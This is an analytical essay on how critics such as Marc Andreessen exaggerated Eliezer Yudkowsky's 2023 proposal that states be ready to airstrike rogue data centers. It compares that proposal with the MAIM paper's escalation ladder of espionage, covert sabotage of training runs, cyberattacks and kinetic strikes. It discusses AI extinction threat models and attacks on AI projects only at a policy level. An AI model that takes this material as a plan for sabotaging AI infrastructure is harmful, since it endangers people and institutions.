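The main text also leaves out the nuclear risk, which appears only in a footnote quoting Matthew Hutson's article in the New Yorker. Hutson links the airstrike to the risk of "a full nuclear exchange", the same slip that Torres made.

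The encyclopedia's editors also got the White House briefing wrong. They credit the essay with "leading a reporter to ask President Joe Biden a question about AI safety", but Doocy asked Jean-Pierre. He mentioned Biden only to ask whether the president was worried about self-aware machines, and Jean-Pierre didn't say. The word "leading" also overstates the essay's role. Doocy's first question was about the pause letter, so he would probably have brought up AI that afternoon even without the essay.

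## How did opponents use the strongest versions?

Some opponents of AI regulation made the essay's proposal sound harsher than it was, rather than milder as Wikipedia's editors did, and attributed it to many people who had never endorsed it. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) both exaggerated the proposal and attributed it too widely in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used airstrikes and nuclear war as evidence that people who fear extinction by AI belong to a cult, and argued that a cult's beliefs should not influence the law.

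### How Andreessen's argument works

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his nearly 7,000-word essay on 6 June, and Guzman (2023) covered it that day in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen later said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. So he was thinking of lawmakers as well as his 1.2 million Twitter followers.

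Andreessen sorts the people who want AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s and the bootleggers who made money from it. In AI, the Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), while the Bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will keep out their competitors. He says it isn't enough to attack these people's motives, and promises to consider their arguments "on their merits".

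His main argument against the risk of extinction is that AI has no wants, because it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it did not evolve by fighting for survival. He calls it a "category error" to expect AI to decide to kill anyone. This argument does not involve airstrikes, and Yudkowsky had tried to answer it in TIME by arguing that an AI could kill people without hating them.

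The airstrikes come in the next paragraph. Andreessen complains that "true believers in killer AI" are getting an enormous amount of media coverage. He says they want "bizarre and extreme restrictions", from a ban on AI development up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". From there he argues roughly as follows:

1. The believers' position is unscientific, extreme and "already calling for physical violence".
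2. He will therefore question their motives, which he says he would not normally do.
3. Some of them want credit for building something important, some are paid to spread alarm, and "AI risk" as a whole has become a cult.
4. Some cults are dangerous and end in "violence and death".
5. A cult's extreme beliefs should not decide "the future of laws and society".

Andreessen can reasonably call an airstrike physical violence, although Yudkowsky would reply that people don't usually call lawful force violence. But a violent proposal is poor evidence of hidden motives. Someone who publicly accepts a risk of nuclear war to stop AI is more likely to be sincere than someone who asks for a new government office. Andreessen had also just said that the Baptists would pass a polygraph test.

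The motives Andreessen suggests don't fit the proposal well either. He applies the first, a wish for credit, to people who are "actually building and funding AI", and illustrates it with John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He may be right about some executives, but he uses Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal as his reason for questioning their motives too, even though they had not called for bombing data centers.

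Andreessen's better charge is that the position is unscientific, and he could have made it without mentioning violence. He asks what would falsify the belief that AI will kill everyone, and "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" Yudkowsky had no good answer to the second question, since he thinks nobody can calculate where the danger begins. This is a serious problem for a policy that would have governments risk a war over a particular data center. A supporter could say that the uncertainty is a reason to stop early, but would then have to explain how early and why at that point.

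### From nuclear war to nuclear strikes

A few paragraphs later, Andreessen describes the proposal in even harsher terms. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great transformation of society is coming, and adds examples in brackets from what he calls the AI risk cult. Where the definition says millenarians think only dramatic events can change the world, he inserts "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI".

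The TIME essay does not call for nuclear strikes on AI. Vice's writer had made the same mistake in the spring, but Andreessen had less excuse, because Yudkowsky had publicly denied suggesting nuclear strikes more than two months earlier, on 31 March. "Unregulated AI" is also a much broader target than a GPU cluster in a country outside an international agreement, since in June 2023 it could have meant nearly every AI system in the world.

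The comparison with millenarianism fits Yudkowsky only in part. He expects a great transformation and thinks ordinary politics can't deal with it. But in the definition, a purified world follows the disaster and believers are rewarded, whereas Yudkowsky expects nobody to survive, believers included. Andreessen gets around this by treating the AI ban itself as the purified world and adding that believers will at least be "acknowledged to have been correct all along". Yudkowsky's deleted tweet about survivors one day reaching the stars would have supported the comparison better.

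A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, objected to this passage and to what its writer called Andreessen's "underhanded insults". Even a good match with millenarianism would not settle much, because people can hold a belief in a religious way and still be right. A reader would still need to look at the evidence to tell.

### The links behind the phrase

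Andreessen attached links to his most alarming phrases. A copy annotated by the literary scholar Alan Jacobs lists the link addresses at the foot of each page in the same order as the phrases, which suggests the following pairs.

| Andreessen's words | Probable link | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "a ban on AI development" | A New York Times article of 29 March 2023 on the pause letter | A pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
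| "military airstrikes on datacenters" | Yudkowsky's TIME essay | A readiness to bomb a data center in a country outside an agreement |
| "nuclear war" | A post on MishTalk, an economics blog | Judging by the words in its address, a willingness to *risk* nuclear war |

If the pairs are right, Andreessen exaggerated all three. The pause letter's signers said they did not want to stop AI development in general, so "ban" misdescribes their position, although Yudkowsky did want a ban on large training runs. The TIME essay does mention an airstrike, but Andreessen leaves out the agreement and the condition.

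The MishTalk link is the most revealing. Its address includes the words "lunatics are willing to risk a global nuclear war". That wording is plainly hostile, but it keeps the word "risk", which Andreessen dropped. He lists nuclear war among "restrictions on AI", which makes it something that campaigners are asking for.

The post's web address also suggests that it was a reaction to the TIME essay. In that case, the airstrikes and the nuclear war both come from the same two sentences in Yudkowsky's essay, and the second link adds only another critic's opinion. A reader seeing two links would naturally assume that at least two people had made such proposals.

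### How one author became a movement

Andreessen doesn't name Yudkowsky in this passage. He writes that "these actors" are arguing for the restrictions, meaning the people he has just described. Some of them say they have studied AI for decades and are now terrified, and some are "actual innovators of the technology". One of the links here leads to a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton had left Google that spring and begun to warn about the technology, but he had not called for airstrikes.

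Andreessen's words "ranging from" are accurate if one campaigner wants a pause and another wants governments to be ready to bomb a data center. But in his next sentence he writes that "they" argue for a stance that may require "large amounts of physical violence and death", and soon afterwards he refers to "these Baptists' position", as if they had only one. By then a reader cannot tell that Hinton and the pause letter's signers wanted anything different from Yudkowsky.

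Andreessen may be describing a position that nobody holds. He says the Baptists argue that the world must take precautions, with violence if necessary, because skeptics "cannot rule out" a catastrophe. The pause letter's signers did want precautions of this kind, asking for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they didn't mention force against other countries. Yudkowsky accepted force because he thought everyone's death was nearly certain, not because nobody could rule it out. Andreessen combined the signers' caution with Yudkowsky's airstrike, and so described someone who would bomb a data center because nobody can prove it is harmless. That position is much easier to dismiss than the signers' or Yudkowsky's.

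Jacobs wrote in the margin beside the airstrike passage that Yudkowsky is "pretty weird" and "scarcely a typical critic of AI", and that Andreessen was describing his extreme views as if all the critics shared them. Jacobs's criticism is useful because he disagrees with Yudkowsky and sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He still thought Andreessen had failed to answer the question, since shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" at people doesn't show that they are mistaken.

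Jacobs also noted that Andreessen had questioned people's motives well before claiming to make an exception. Andreessen had already called the Bootleggers "manipulative and venal" and said that anyone paid a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one of them. Jacobs followed one of the links there to a report by Stanford researchers that described many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

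In a published reply to Andreessen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is safe because people own and control it, since people also owned and controlled the reactor. One of Patel's readers objected that nuclear bombs exist and viruses demonstrably spread out of control, while an AI with a mind of its own is science fiction, and that governments should not write laws against imagined things.

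One of Patel's readers defended Andreessen by explaining why he had not engaged with his opponents' arguments. Andreessen thinks AI safety people are like a religious cult, the reader wrote, and "You can't argue with a religious cult". In the reader's view, all one can do is say so publicly and hope that its followers drift away. This is consistent, but it makes the cult comparison very convenient for Andreessen, because once the whole movement is taken to share Yudkowsky's proposal, and anyone who shares it is considered a cultist, he doesn't have to answer Hinton either.

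### Other critics, before and since

Mike Solana used the essay in this way before Andreessen did. Soon after it appeared, he wrote in the newsletter Pirate Wires that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot". Yudkowsky doesn't claim in the essay that the chatbots of 2023 would kill anyone. Solana then listed the essay's "essential prescriptions", one of which was to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters, including any nuclear power". The first item on his list contains a real quotation from Yudkowsky, so a reader could easily take the rest for his words too.

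Solana named Yudkowsky throughout and quoted the nuclear sentence in full. Where Andreessen treated the extreme proposal as a sign of fanaticism, Solana doubted that Yudkowsky fully believed in the danger, because he was giving podcast interviews instead of taking up arms against "the engineers down the block". He compared this to opponents of abortion who call it murder but don't plant bombs. Taken together, the two criticisms would make a worried person a cultist for proposing force and a fraud for not using it. Solana's argument is also weak on its own, because Yudkowsky thinks a private attack would achieve nothing, and people seldom do what they expect to be useless.

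Other critics kept some parts of the proposal and changed others. In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt (2023), who writes about what she calls AI panic, turned it into the nickname "Eliezer -Destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike- Yudkowsky". The words in the middle are an exact quotation, but she leaves out the preceding "be willing to", which turns a request for readiness into an order. She attributes the words correctly, and gives Sam Altman a different nickname. A later Futurism article shortened Futurism's own headline to introduce Yudkowsky as someone who "has previously called for bombing machine learning data centers". This paraphrase left out all the conditions, and the article used it only to characterize him in a story about an interview in which he had said that everyone was going to die.

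Perkins, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, went further than any of these. He wrote that Yudkowsky was "calling for literal nuclear strikes and great power war" over a threat that nobody had proved to be real. Yudkowsky called for neither. Perkins was careful to add that most AI researchers didn't share Yudkowsky's view. He also predicted that such dramatic warnings would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. This fear is reasonable even though he was wrong about the nuclear strikes, because someone who believes that everyone is about to die may turn violent without having read about any strikes.

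Haldar made the opposite error in *AI doomers will doom us*, attributing one person's position to a whole group. He opens by saying that the AI doomers are everywhere and "want to start blowing up stuff", but Yudkowsky is the only one he names who wants this. His next sentence says Yudkowsky advocates striking data centers that might be training an AGI, "even at the risk" of a nuclear exchange. That is a decent paraphrase and much better than his opening, though it omits the international agreement that the strikes would enforce.

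A reader of the newsletter Human Progress came closer on both counts. He described Yudkowsky as proposing "that nations should be willing to bomb datacenters", which includes the states and their willingness to act but omits the international agreement. He used it against "some" leading figures of the AI alignment movement, who he thought had moved very quickly from calling AI risky to demanding extraordinary measures. That criticism fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he had been warning about AI for some twenty years, but "some" is much more accurate than Andreessen's "these actors".

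The harsh version was still in circulation in 2026. On 5 January that year, a16z re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a podcast in which Andreessen discussed his essay with a partner at his firm shortly after publishing it. The notes to the re-release direct listeners to the essay, which contains the claim, but don't mention airstrikes or Yudkowsky.

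Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (April 2026), a summary of Andreessen's essay, does repeat it. It describes the AI safety movement as an apocalypse cult with "extreme beliefs about airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war to prevent AI development". Andreessen had mentioned that some of the actors he described wanted only a ban. The summary omits this, so it attributes the beliefs to the entire movement and presents nuclear war as a means of preventing ordinary AI development. Readers would have to go back to Andreessen's essay and follow its link to TIME to learn that the proposal came from a particular author and was conditional.

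In the comments on a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book at the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader predicted that the United States and China would both sign a treaty on large data centers and then build hidden ones. Another replied that each country's spies would probably find the other's clusters, and quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about nuclear exchange word for word as a reason not to get caught. He wasn't attacking Yudkowsky, and he applied the sentence to countries that sign and cheat, which the essay doesn't discuss. But because he quoted it exactly, other readers could judge whether it applied.

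### When a movement should answer for its member

Yudkowsky's allies can't dismiss all of this by saying he spoke only for himself. Many people regard him as a founder of their field, he started one of its main forums, and some members of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum defended the airstrike proposal. When a movement's best-known writer proposes something this drastic in a national magazine, outsiders may fairly ask other members whether they agree. Solana complained in Pirate Wires that respected people in technology had not objected to the essay, and it was fair of him to hold their silence against them.

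In the Effective Altruism Forum's first discussion of the essay, the commenter who started the argument over wording criticized the community as a member of it. If "a very prominent member" wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, the commenter wrote, then people should get serious about rejecting naive utilitarianism, by which the commenter meant doing something that sounds crazy because a quick calculation suggests it would have the best results. The criticism is severe, but the commenter described the proposal as a commitment by governments and blamed the community for a habit of thought that its members could examine in themselves. Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that his reasoning wasn't quick, or that the habit wasn't his. They could not have usefully answered the claim that they were all in a cult that wanted nuclear strikes.

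Political parties face the same problem. If a party's founder calls for conscription, a reporter can fairly ask every candidate about it and call any who refuse to answer evasive. But it would be unfair to report that the party's candidates want conscription, especially a candidate whose own platform the founder has rejected as too weak. The pause letter's signers were in nearly the same position as that candidate, since Yudkowsky thought their letter asked for too little.

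Some people also bear more of the responsibility than others. Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI campaign for a treaty much like his, so they should tell the public clearly how they would enforce it. A forum member who defended the airstrikes should answer for that defense. Hinton didn't have to explain the TIME essay merely because he had also become afraid of AI.

Andreessen could have made a strong attack without changing what Yudkowsky said. He could have written that a founder of AI safety research wanted allied governments to be ready to bomb a data center in a country that had refused to join their treaty, even at some risk of nuclear war. He could then have asked Hinton and the letter's signers whether they agreed. That would probably have alarmed policymakers in Washington.

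## Did stating the force openly help or harm the author's cause?

Andreessen could use the airstrike sentence against a whole movement only because Yudkowsky had published it in a magazine. Many people who shared Yudkowsky's fears saw this risk almost at once, and some thought he should not have said how the ban would be enforced. Their case is reasonable, because the sentence seems to have made other people in AI policy reluctant to mention force. The successes his supporters cite also probably came more from his prediction that everyone will die than from the airstrike sentence.

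### Praise for naming the price

One LessWrong user didn't expect governments to adopt a moratorium soon but liked the essay because Yudkowsky "spells out exactly how huge an ask is actually needed". The user thought the Overton window, the range of policies people can discuss without seeming mad, had already widened in the weeks before, and hoped the essay would prepare the way for later steps.

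The same user saw another advantage in the essay, which was harder to suspect of commercial motives than the pause letter. Many programmers on the forum Hacker News suspected that the letter was a maneuver by companies losing the race to build AI. A company that is behind might want its rivals to stop for six months, but it would hardly ask governments to close its own clusters for good. This is a good point, though it depends on the essay's call for an indefinite halt and not on the airstrike.

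Other supporters cared more about honesty. One thought that people working on alignment had in effect deceived the public, without lying, by keeping a years-long debate about extinction to themselves. Someone replied that the debate was hardly secret, since President Obama had discussed superintelligence with Wired in 2016 and his administration had cited MIRI's papers in a report. When an interviewer suggested saving the public's alarm for a more dangerous model, perhaps GPT-6, Yudkowsky himself mocked the idea of waiting for the perfect moment as a "galaxy-brained clever political move".

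A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that extreme demands can help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. The commenter admitted there was little evidence for this, but thought the existing evidence suggested that radicals make a cause more visible and increase support for its milder groups.

Supporters most often cited a reporter's question about the essay at a White House briefing. A forum user shared the clip and compared it to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which officials laugh off a comet. A blogger who shared much of Yudkowsky's worry took the question as a sign that boldness can work. But the reporter had quoted only the prediction that everyone will die. He might have asked the same question if the essay had not mentioned an airstrike, so the briefing is evidence that frightening predictions get attention, not that being open about force helps. The blogger partly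 recognized this, writing that it was hard to know which parts of the boldness "are doing the work".

The essay's week as TIME's most visited page is weak evidence for the same reason. TIME's headlines didn't mention force, so the mention of force couldn't have attracted readers who came through those headlines. Some other readers presumably came because they saw a headline elsewhere about bombing.

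### Doubts among people who agreed with him

The blogger would have asked for the same ban but left out "the two key often quoted sentences", accepting that the result would have been less stark. He didn't claim that Yudkowsky, given his beliefs, had chosen wrongly. But he reported that in the loudest replies, people skipped the question of whether AI would kill everyone and described the essay as a call for violence. He also reported that the economist Tyler Cowen took this openness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent.

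A LessWrong user also found the mention of an airstrike "unhelpful" at first, thinking that Yudkowsky could have just written "make it illegal". The user then reconsidered, reasoning that politicians often promise long prison sentences for breaking a law they want to pass, and that perhaps voters like a proposal better when it comes with a punishment. That may be true for burglary, but it seems less likely for a punishment that could start a war, since the voters might be among the people who suffer from it.

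Another LessWrong user read the essay as a gamble by someone who expects to lose and so prefers wild moves. This user was "vaguely annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams", whose work they thought would probably get harder. Someone replied that the essay was "actually just great" for changing policy and that they couldn't see how it would hurt other proposals. They worried more about the pause letter, because if its policy failed, the same people would look bad when they returned with a better one.

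Andreessen's June 2023 essay gave the worried user some support, because it attributed the airstrike proposal to people who had never made it, which hurt their reputation. The essay doesn't show that anyone's research became harder, and the people who predicted this didn't say how they would know.

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum changed his mind during the discussion. At first he expected the essay to fail and people worried about AI to "lose credibility" with those who wanted to use it for good. Then he noticed that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter, and he began to see a path to much more investment in alignment. A Twitter follow is very slight evidence, but his reaction shows how quickly people were revising their guesses.

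Some objected to Yudkowsky's certainty more than to the airstrike. One LessWrong user wrote that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying "everyone will die" without expressing any doubt. The same user thought readers would take the email about Nina's tooth for a typical conversation among AI researchers, when it came from the partner of someone whose views were extreme for the field. A parent in the thread answered that he had felt the same about his own daughter for two years. He guessed that most people building AGI put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, and thought the passage gave the public a more accurate picture of how seriously experts took the danger.

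The complaint about certainty is also relevant to the airstrike. A commenter who put the risk at 1% wrote that at such odds nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged", while at 50% nearly everyone would support them. He wanted a reason to raise his estimate from 1% to 50%. Someone else pointed out that the essay hardly gave one, since Yudkowsky asserted that AI would kill everyone without really arguing why it would want to. Many readers therefore learned what harm the policy might do before they had any reason to support it. A stronger argument in the same space might have helped Yudkowsky's cause more than removing the airstrike.

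Another critic wrote that Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed proposal with people who knew AI policy, and pointed to it, before giving millions of TIME readers an emotional appeal with vague references to airstrikes and nuclear conflict.

### Four friends

Nearly all of these people were guessing how outsiders would react, but one Effective Altruism Forum member asked some. She sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI, belong to the effective altruism community or live near San Francisco, and had them check her summary of what they told her.

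The first friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts thought it possible and favored drastically slowing development. The second found the basic worry intuitive and wanted safeguards, but called the essay overwrought and noticed gaps in its argument.

One forum member described the reactions of four friends, whom she calls very smart and reasonable. The first two accepted the worry, but neither ended up wanting what Yudkowsky wanted. This suggests that the essay may have been better at raising concern than at winning support for its policy, though four friends of one person can't represent TIME's readers. Perkins, the forum member who had accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes, strongly disagreed with showing the essay to outsiders at all, in case it put them off effective altruism, but someone reminded him that TIME's print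 edition had 1.6 million readers.

### A strategy paper that discusses the same attacks

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes attacks on data centers at much greater length than Yudkowsky's essay. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Each power would expect the other to sabotage its project, so neither would try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other.

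They arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Spying on the rival's AI developers, for instance through their phones and office messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, or quietly damaging a training run so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. "Kinetic" attacks on the same targets, which means blowing them up.
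5. Wider hostilities, including large attacks on many data centers and threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the fourth step "likely unnecessary". They want countries to tell one another the steps in advance, put large data centers far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a building that only runs ordinary services. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks, partly to avoid needing missiles.

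MAIM is in some respects more aggressive than the essay's proposal. Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement first, but under MAIM a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival" finds the risk unacceptable. China and the United States could each sabotage the other's projects on their own judgment. The attackers might also extort employees into tampering with a model, while Yudkowsky's target was a datacenter.

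Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Yudkowsky held nearly the same view of treaties in 2023, but he concluded that the treaty should come with the threat, whereas they think the threat can achieve most of the same result without a treaty. In the LessWrong discussion of the TIME essay, one commenter had already wished for something like MAIM, hoping that if every country sabotaged the others' AI projects, the world might "uncoordinate" its way to not building AI.

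They also address a problem with Yudkowsky's Osirak example, which is that a government might respond to a strike by building underground. They estimate that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. If they are right, a strike might delay the government by several years. But this is a forecast, since nobody has tried to build an underground data center at that scale.

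### How reporters and bloggers described the paper

News coverage of MAIM was mild. Fortune (2025) compared it with nuclear deterrence and reported that the three men considered transparency and international cooperation critical. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* led with their warning that the United States should not start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, because rivals would respond with "retaliation or sabotage". That is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean only hacking.

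Delaney was more explicit in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He wrote that countries would launch cyberattacks on foreign data centers "or even kinetic strikes" on the computing and energy supply. He then broke the argument into three claims and two conclusions that he could check. Far fewer people treated the TIME essay this way in 2023.

The physicist and video maker Hossenfelder made the paper sound more extreme in her title, *Ex Google CEO Calls For Mutually Assured AI-Destruction*, much as Futurism had done with the essay. She changed "malfunction" to "destruction" and presented a prediction with recommendations as a call, though her text below the title uses the correct term.

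People who shared the worry disagreed about MAIM too. Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, called it a "highly not crazy proposal" if its assumptions held, but doubted several of them. He thought governments might not recognize that a rival was close to superintelligence, or might recognize it and fail to act, as they did when North Korea built nuclear weapons. A few months of sabotage might not achieve much, and firing missiles at many data centers would probably lead to full-scale war. Vice's writer had made that last objection to Yudkowsky, much less patiently. A LessWrong reader complained that the three men dismiss a peaceful moratorium as unrealistic while accepting what sounds like a "Hot War" as normal.

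MAIM had enough critics that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) published a reply in September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The March paper had described MAIM mainly as the situation great powers were already in, but the reply's title presents it as an option to choose.

### A book and a draft agreement

That same month, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which repeats the demand for a halt and the willingness to use force. According to one hostile reviewer, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring by an international body. He wrote that nations would also have to be ready to bomb unregistered data centers, even at the risk of nuclear war, because, in the book's words, "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The reviewer considered these prescriptions "basically nonsense".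 His summary is still fairer than most of what critics wrote about the essay in 2023, because it specifies that states would do the bombing, describes it as something they must be ready to do, and includes the word "risks".

Two months later, four researchers at MIRI produced roughly what the critic who wanted more homework had asked for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training and stop research that leads toward superintelligence, but people would keep the safe AI applications they already have. Much of the plan concerns verification, because the members would not trust one another. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

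| Text | Who would act | Against what | What comes before force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The TIME essay (2023) | States in an agreement | A GPU cluster in a country outside it | An agreement and an intelligence report |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Any rival great power | An AI project that might bring dominance or disaster, and its power supply | Spying, covert sabotage and open cyberattacks |
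| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as the reviewer describes it | Nations enforcing the limits | Unregistered data centers | International monitoring of anyone with more than eight top GPUs |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025), in its abstract | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Legal bans and verification, with no mention of force |

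The 2023 critics of the airstrike sentence might have preferred the abstract of the draft agreement. A politician could endorse every sentence of it without having to discuss a war. But someone who read only the abstract would know as little about enforcement as readers of the Fox News article.

Reviewers of the book mostly objected to its argument or its prose. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls it an "extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress", which mentions the ban but not the bombing. Although Lawfare is a national security site, the headline of Kraus's (2025) review there, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is about the evidence for doom rather than military enforcement. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Transformer's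 *Book Review* said that the book ought to be a wake-up call but was unfortunately "such a chore to read".

None of those headlines or subtitles mentions an airstrike, although the proposal had hardly changed since 2023, when several outlets put bombing or nuclear war in the headline.

One critic of the book wanted a description free of his own bias, so he gave a copy to the chatbot GPT-5 Pro and asked what the book argued. The answer included "neutralizing rogue datacenters" if necessary. When he asked what readers would think the book was about, it gave a blunter summary in which governments must be prepared to "sabotage or bomb" datacenters. A chatbot's guess is no substitute for asking readers, but the same difference has appeared before.

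### Why did the strategy paper meet less ridicule?

People on LessWrong argued about this soon after Hendrycks and colleagues published. A commenter who worked in Washington was glad that they had listed missile attacks as an option and couldn't understand why people in AI policy avoided the subject. American officials had openly accepted that they might answer some cyberattacks with bombs. The commenter wrote that the real gaffe in Washington would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out ever using the military against it.

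Another commenter blamed the reception of the TIME essay for making people in AI policy reluctant to mention force. Opponents had made fun of Yudkowsky for mentioning it, and people in AI policy assumed the same would happen to them. Some had told the commenter that the airstrike sentence was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, citing mocking Twitter threads as evidence. The commenter thought many of them would admit in private that force could be appropriate, but saw saying so publicly as a needless risk.

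This is the best evidence that the sentence did harm, because it describes how people's behavior changed, not just a worry that it might. But it comes from one person's conversations, and that person thought the others were partly mistaken. The mockery was real, but people who dislike the idea of regulating AI would have found something else to mock. If policy researchers then stopped discussing enforcement among themselves, some of the damage came from their own caution.

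A third commenter thought Yudkowsky could have written a better article for a national security audience. This commenter wrote that, in broad outline, the essay's proposal is "not too different" from the ladder in the strategy paper, but objected that Yudkowsky never mentions a ladder or explains how governments would reach an agreement, track the chips or catch cheats. The commenter also thought officials would have found more evidence and expert opinion easier to use than an argument from first principles. The commenter is a little unfair, since the essay does call for tracking every GPU sold and lowering the limit on computing power over time, though it doesn't explain how anyone would do these things.

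*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) probably did meet less ridicule than Yudkowsky's essay, since no headline about it was as harsh as "Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". The people in the thread took this for granted, though, and nobody counted. Some readers did ridicule the paper. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter called its authors "deeply unserious people" and accused Hendrycks, who had helped write a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, of only pretending not to be a doomer. Someone else asked whether the commenter had an actual argument.

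Some evidence suggests that the authors' standing affected the reception. Gizmodo's and Hossenfelder's headlines both lead with Schmidt, the former head of Google, and neither mentions Hendrycks, the safety researcher. A former chief executive is hard to dismiss as a crank who hates technology. The hostile Hacker News commenter instead attacked Hendrycks, which is also consistent with this, since he is the author most like Yudkowsky.

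The difference in audience explains less than it first seems to. The paper was long and written in the style of strategists, and it pleased at least one person in Washington. But its authors also summarized it in an op-ed in TIME, which had also published Yudkowsky, so writing for TIME can't by itself explain the trouble he got into.

The vocabulary probably helped. "Kinetic attack" means much the same as "airstrike" to a soldier but very little to anyone else, and some reporters repeated the calmer terms "malfunction" and "sabotage". Hossenfelder's headline, which put the terms in plainer words, sounded much less calm.

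The escalation ladder is a clear difference between the two texts. Hendrycks and colleagues put three kinds of milder attack before any explosion and expect not to need the explosion, while Yudkowsky goes from an intelligence report to an airstrike in one sentence. Some readers may not have cared about the difference, but a reporter summarizing the ladder has to choose among several steps, and the essay had only one.

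Hendrycks and colleagues mostly predict what states will do, and on bombing they write only that "some leaders may contemplate" it. Yudkowsky tells governments to be ready to attack, so he sounds like an advocate, while they sound like analysts even if their prediction serves as a warning. Commenters in the thread paid little attention to this difference in grammar. Yudkowsky also followed the airstrike with a sentence about nuclear exchange, and nothing in the other paper's description of the escalation ladder is as easy to quote against its writers.

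The remaining explanation is the passage of time. One participant recalled worrying in 2023 that the essay would make "safety as a whole" look bad. By 2025 so many different people were worried about AI that each could speak without embarrassing the rest. The book offers a rough test, because Yudkowsky was its main author and made nearly the same proposal, yet reviewers in 2025 paid less attention to the bombing. If his lack of standing had been the whole problem in 2023, it should have been a problem again. The test is far from conclusive, because reviewers had 272 pages to discuss and the airstrike was no longer novel. Still, it suggests that some of the change came from the passage of time and not from Schmidt.

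The text is evidence that the ladder and the vocabulary differed, the headlines are evidence that the authors' fame did too, and the book's reception is modest evidence that the passage of time made a difference. How much each factor mattered is unknown.

### Did Yudkowsky change his wording?

Yudkowsky's proposal has become more specific since 2023, but no milder. In 2023 he wrote only of "large" clusters, while the book sets the limit at eight GPUs, about as many as a single server holds. That limit is so strict that it could apply to a university department. The target of force has also changed, as it had in his TED talk, from any cluster in a country outside the agreement to a data center that has avoided registration or monitoring.

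In the North Korean example in his 2026 essay on law and extinction, Yudkowsky also added an ultimatum before the strike. Hendrycks and colleagues describe many more steps of escalation, but the ultimatum answers part of the complaint that he had gone straight to the airstrike.

The rest of Yudkowsky's position has stayed the same. States would still use physical force, even if the other side has nuclear weapons, and he still ranks AI as a greater danger than nuclear war. He does not say in these restatements that the 2023 sentence was a mistake.

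Yudkowsky's tone may matter as much as his proposals. In the LessWrong post *The title is reasonable*, a defender of the book thinks it presents its claims reasonably, but complains that in live conversation Yudkowsky often sounds as if he were "talking to idiots". A reviewer of the book noticed that each side in the wider dispute conveniently thinks the message it honestly believes is also the better publicity. MIRI's people think the public is tired of careful messages and will respond to a frank one, while the moderates think caution preserves access to government and industry.

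### What the polls asked

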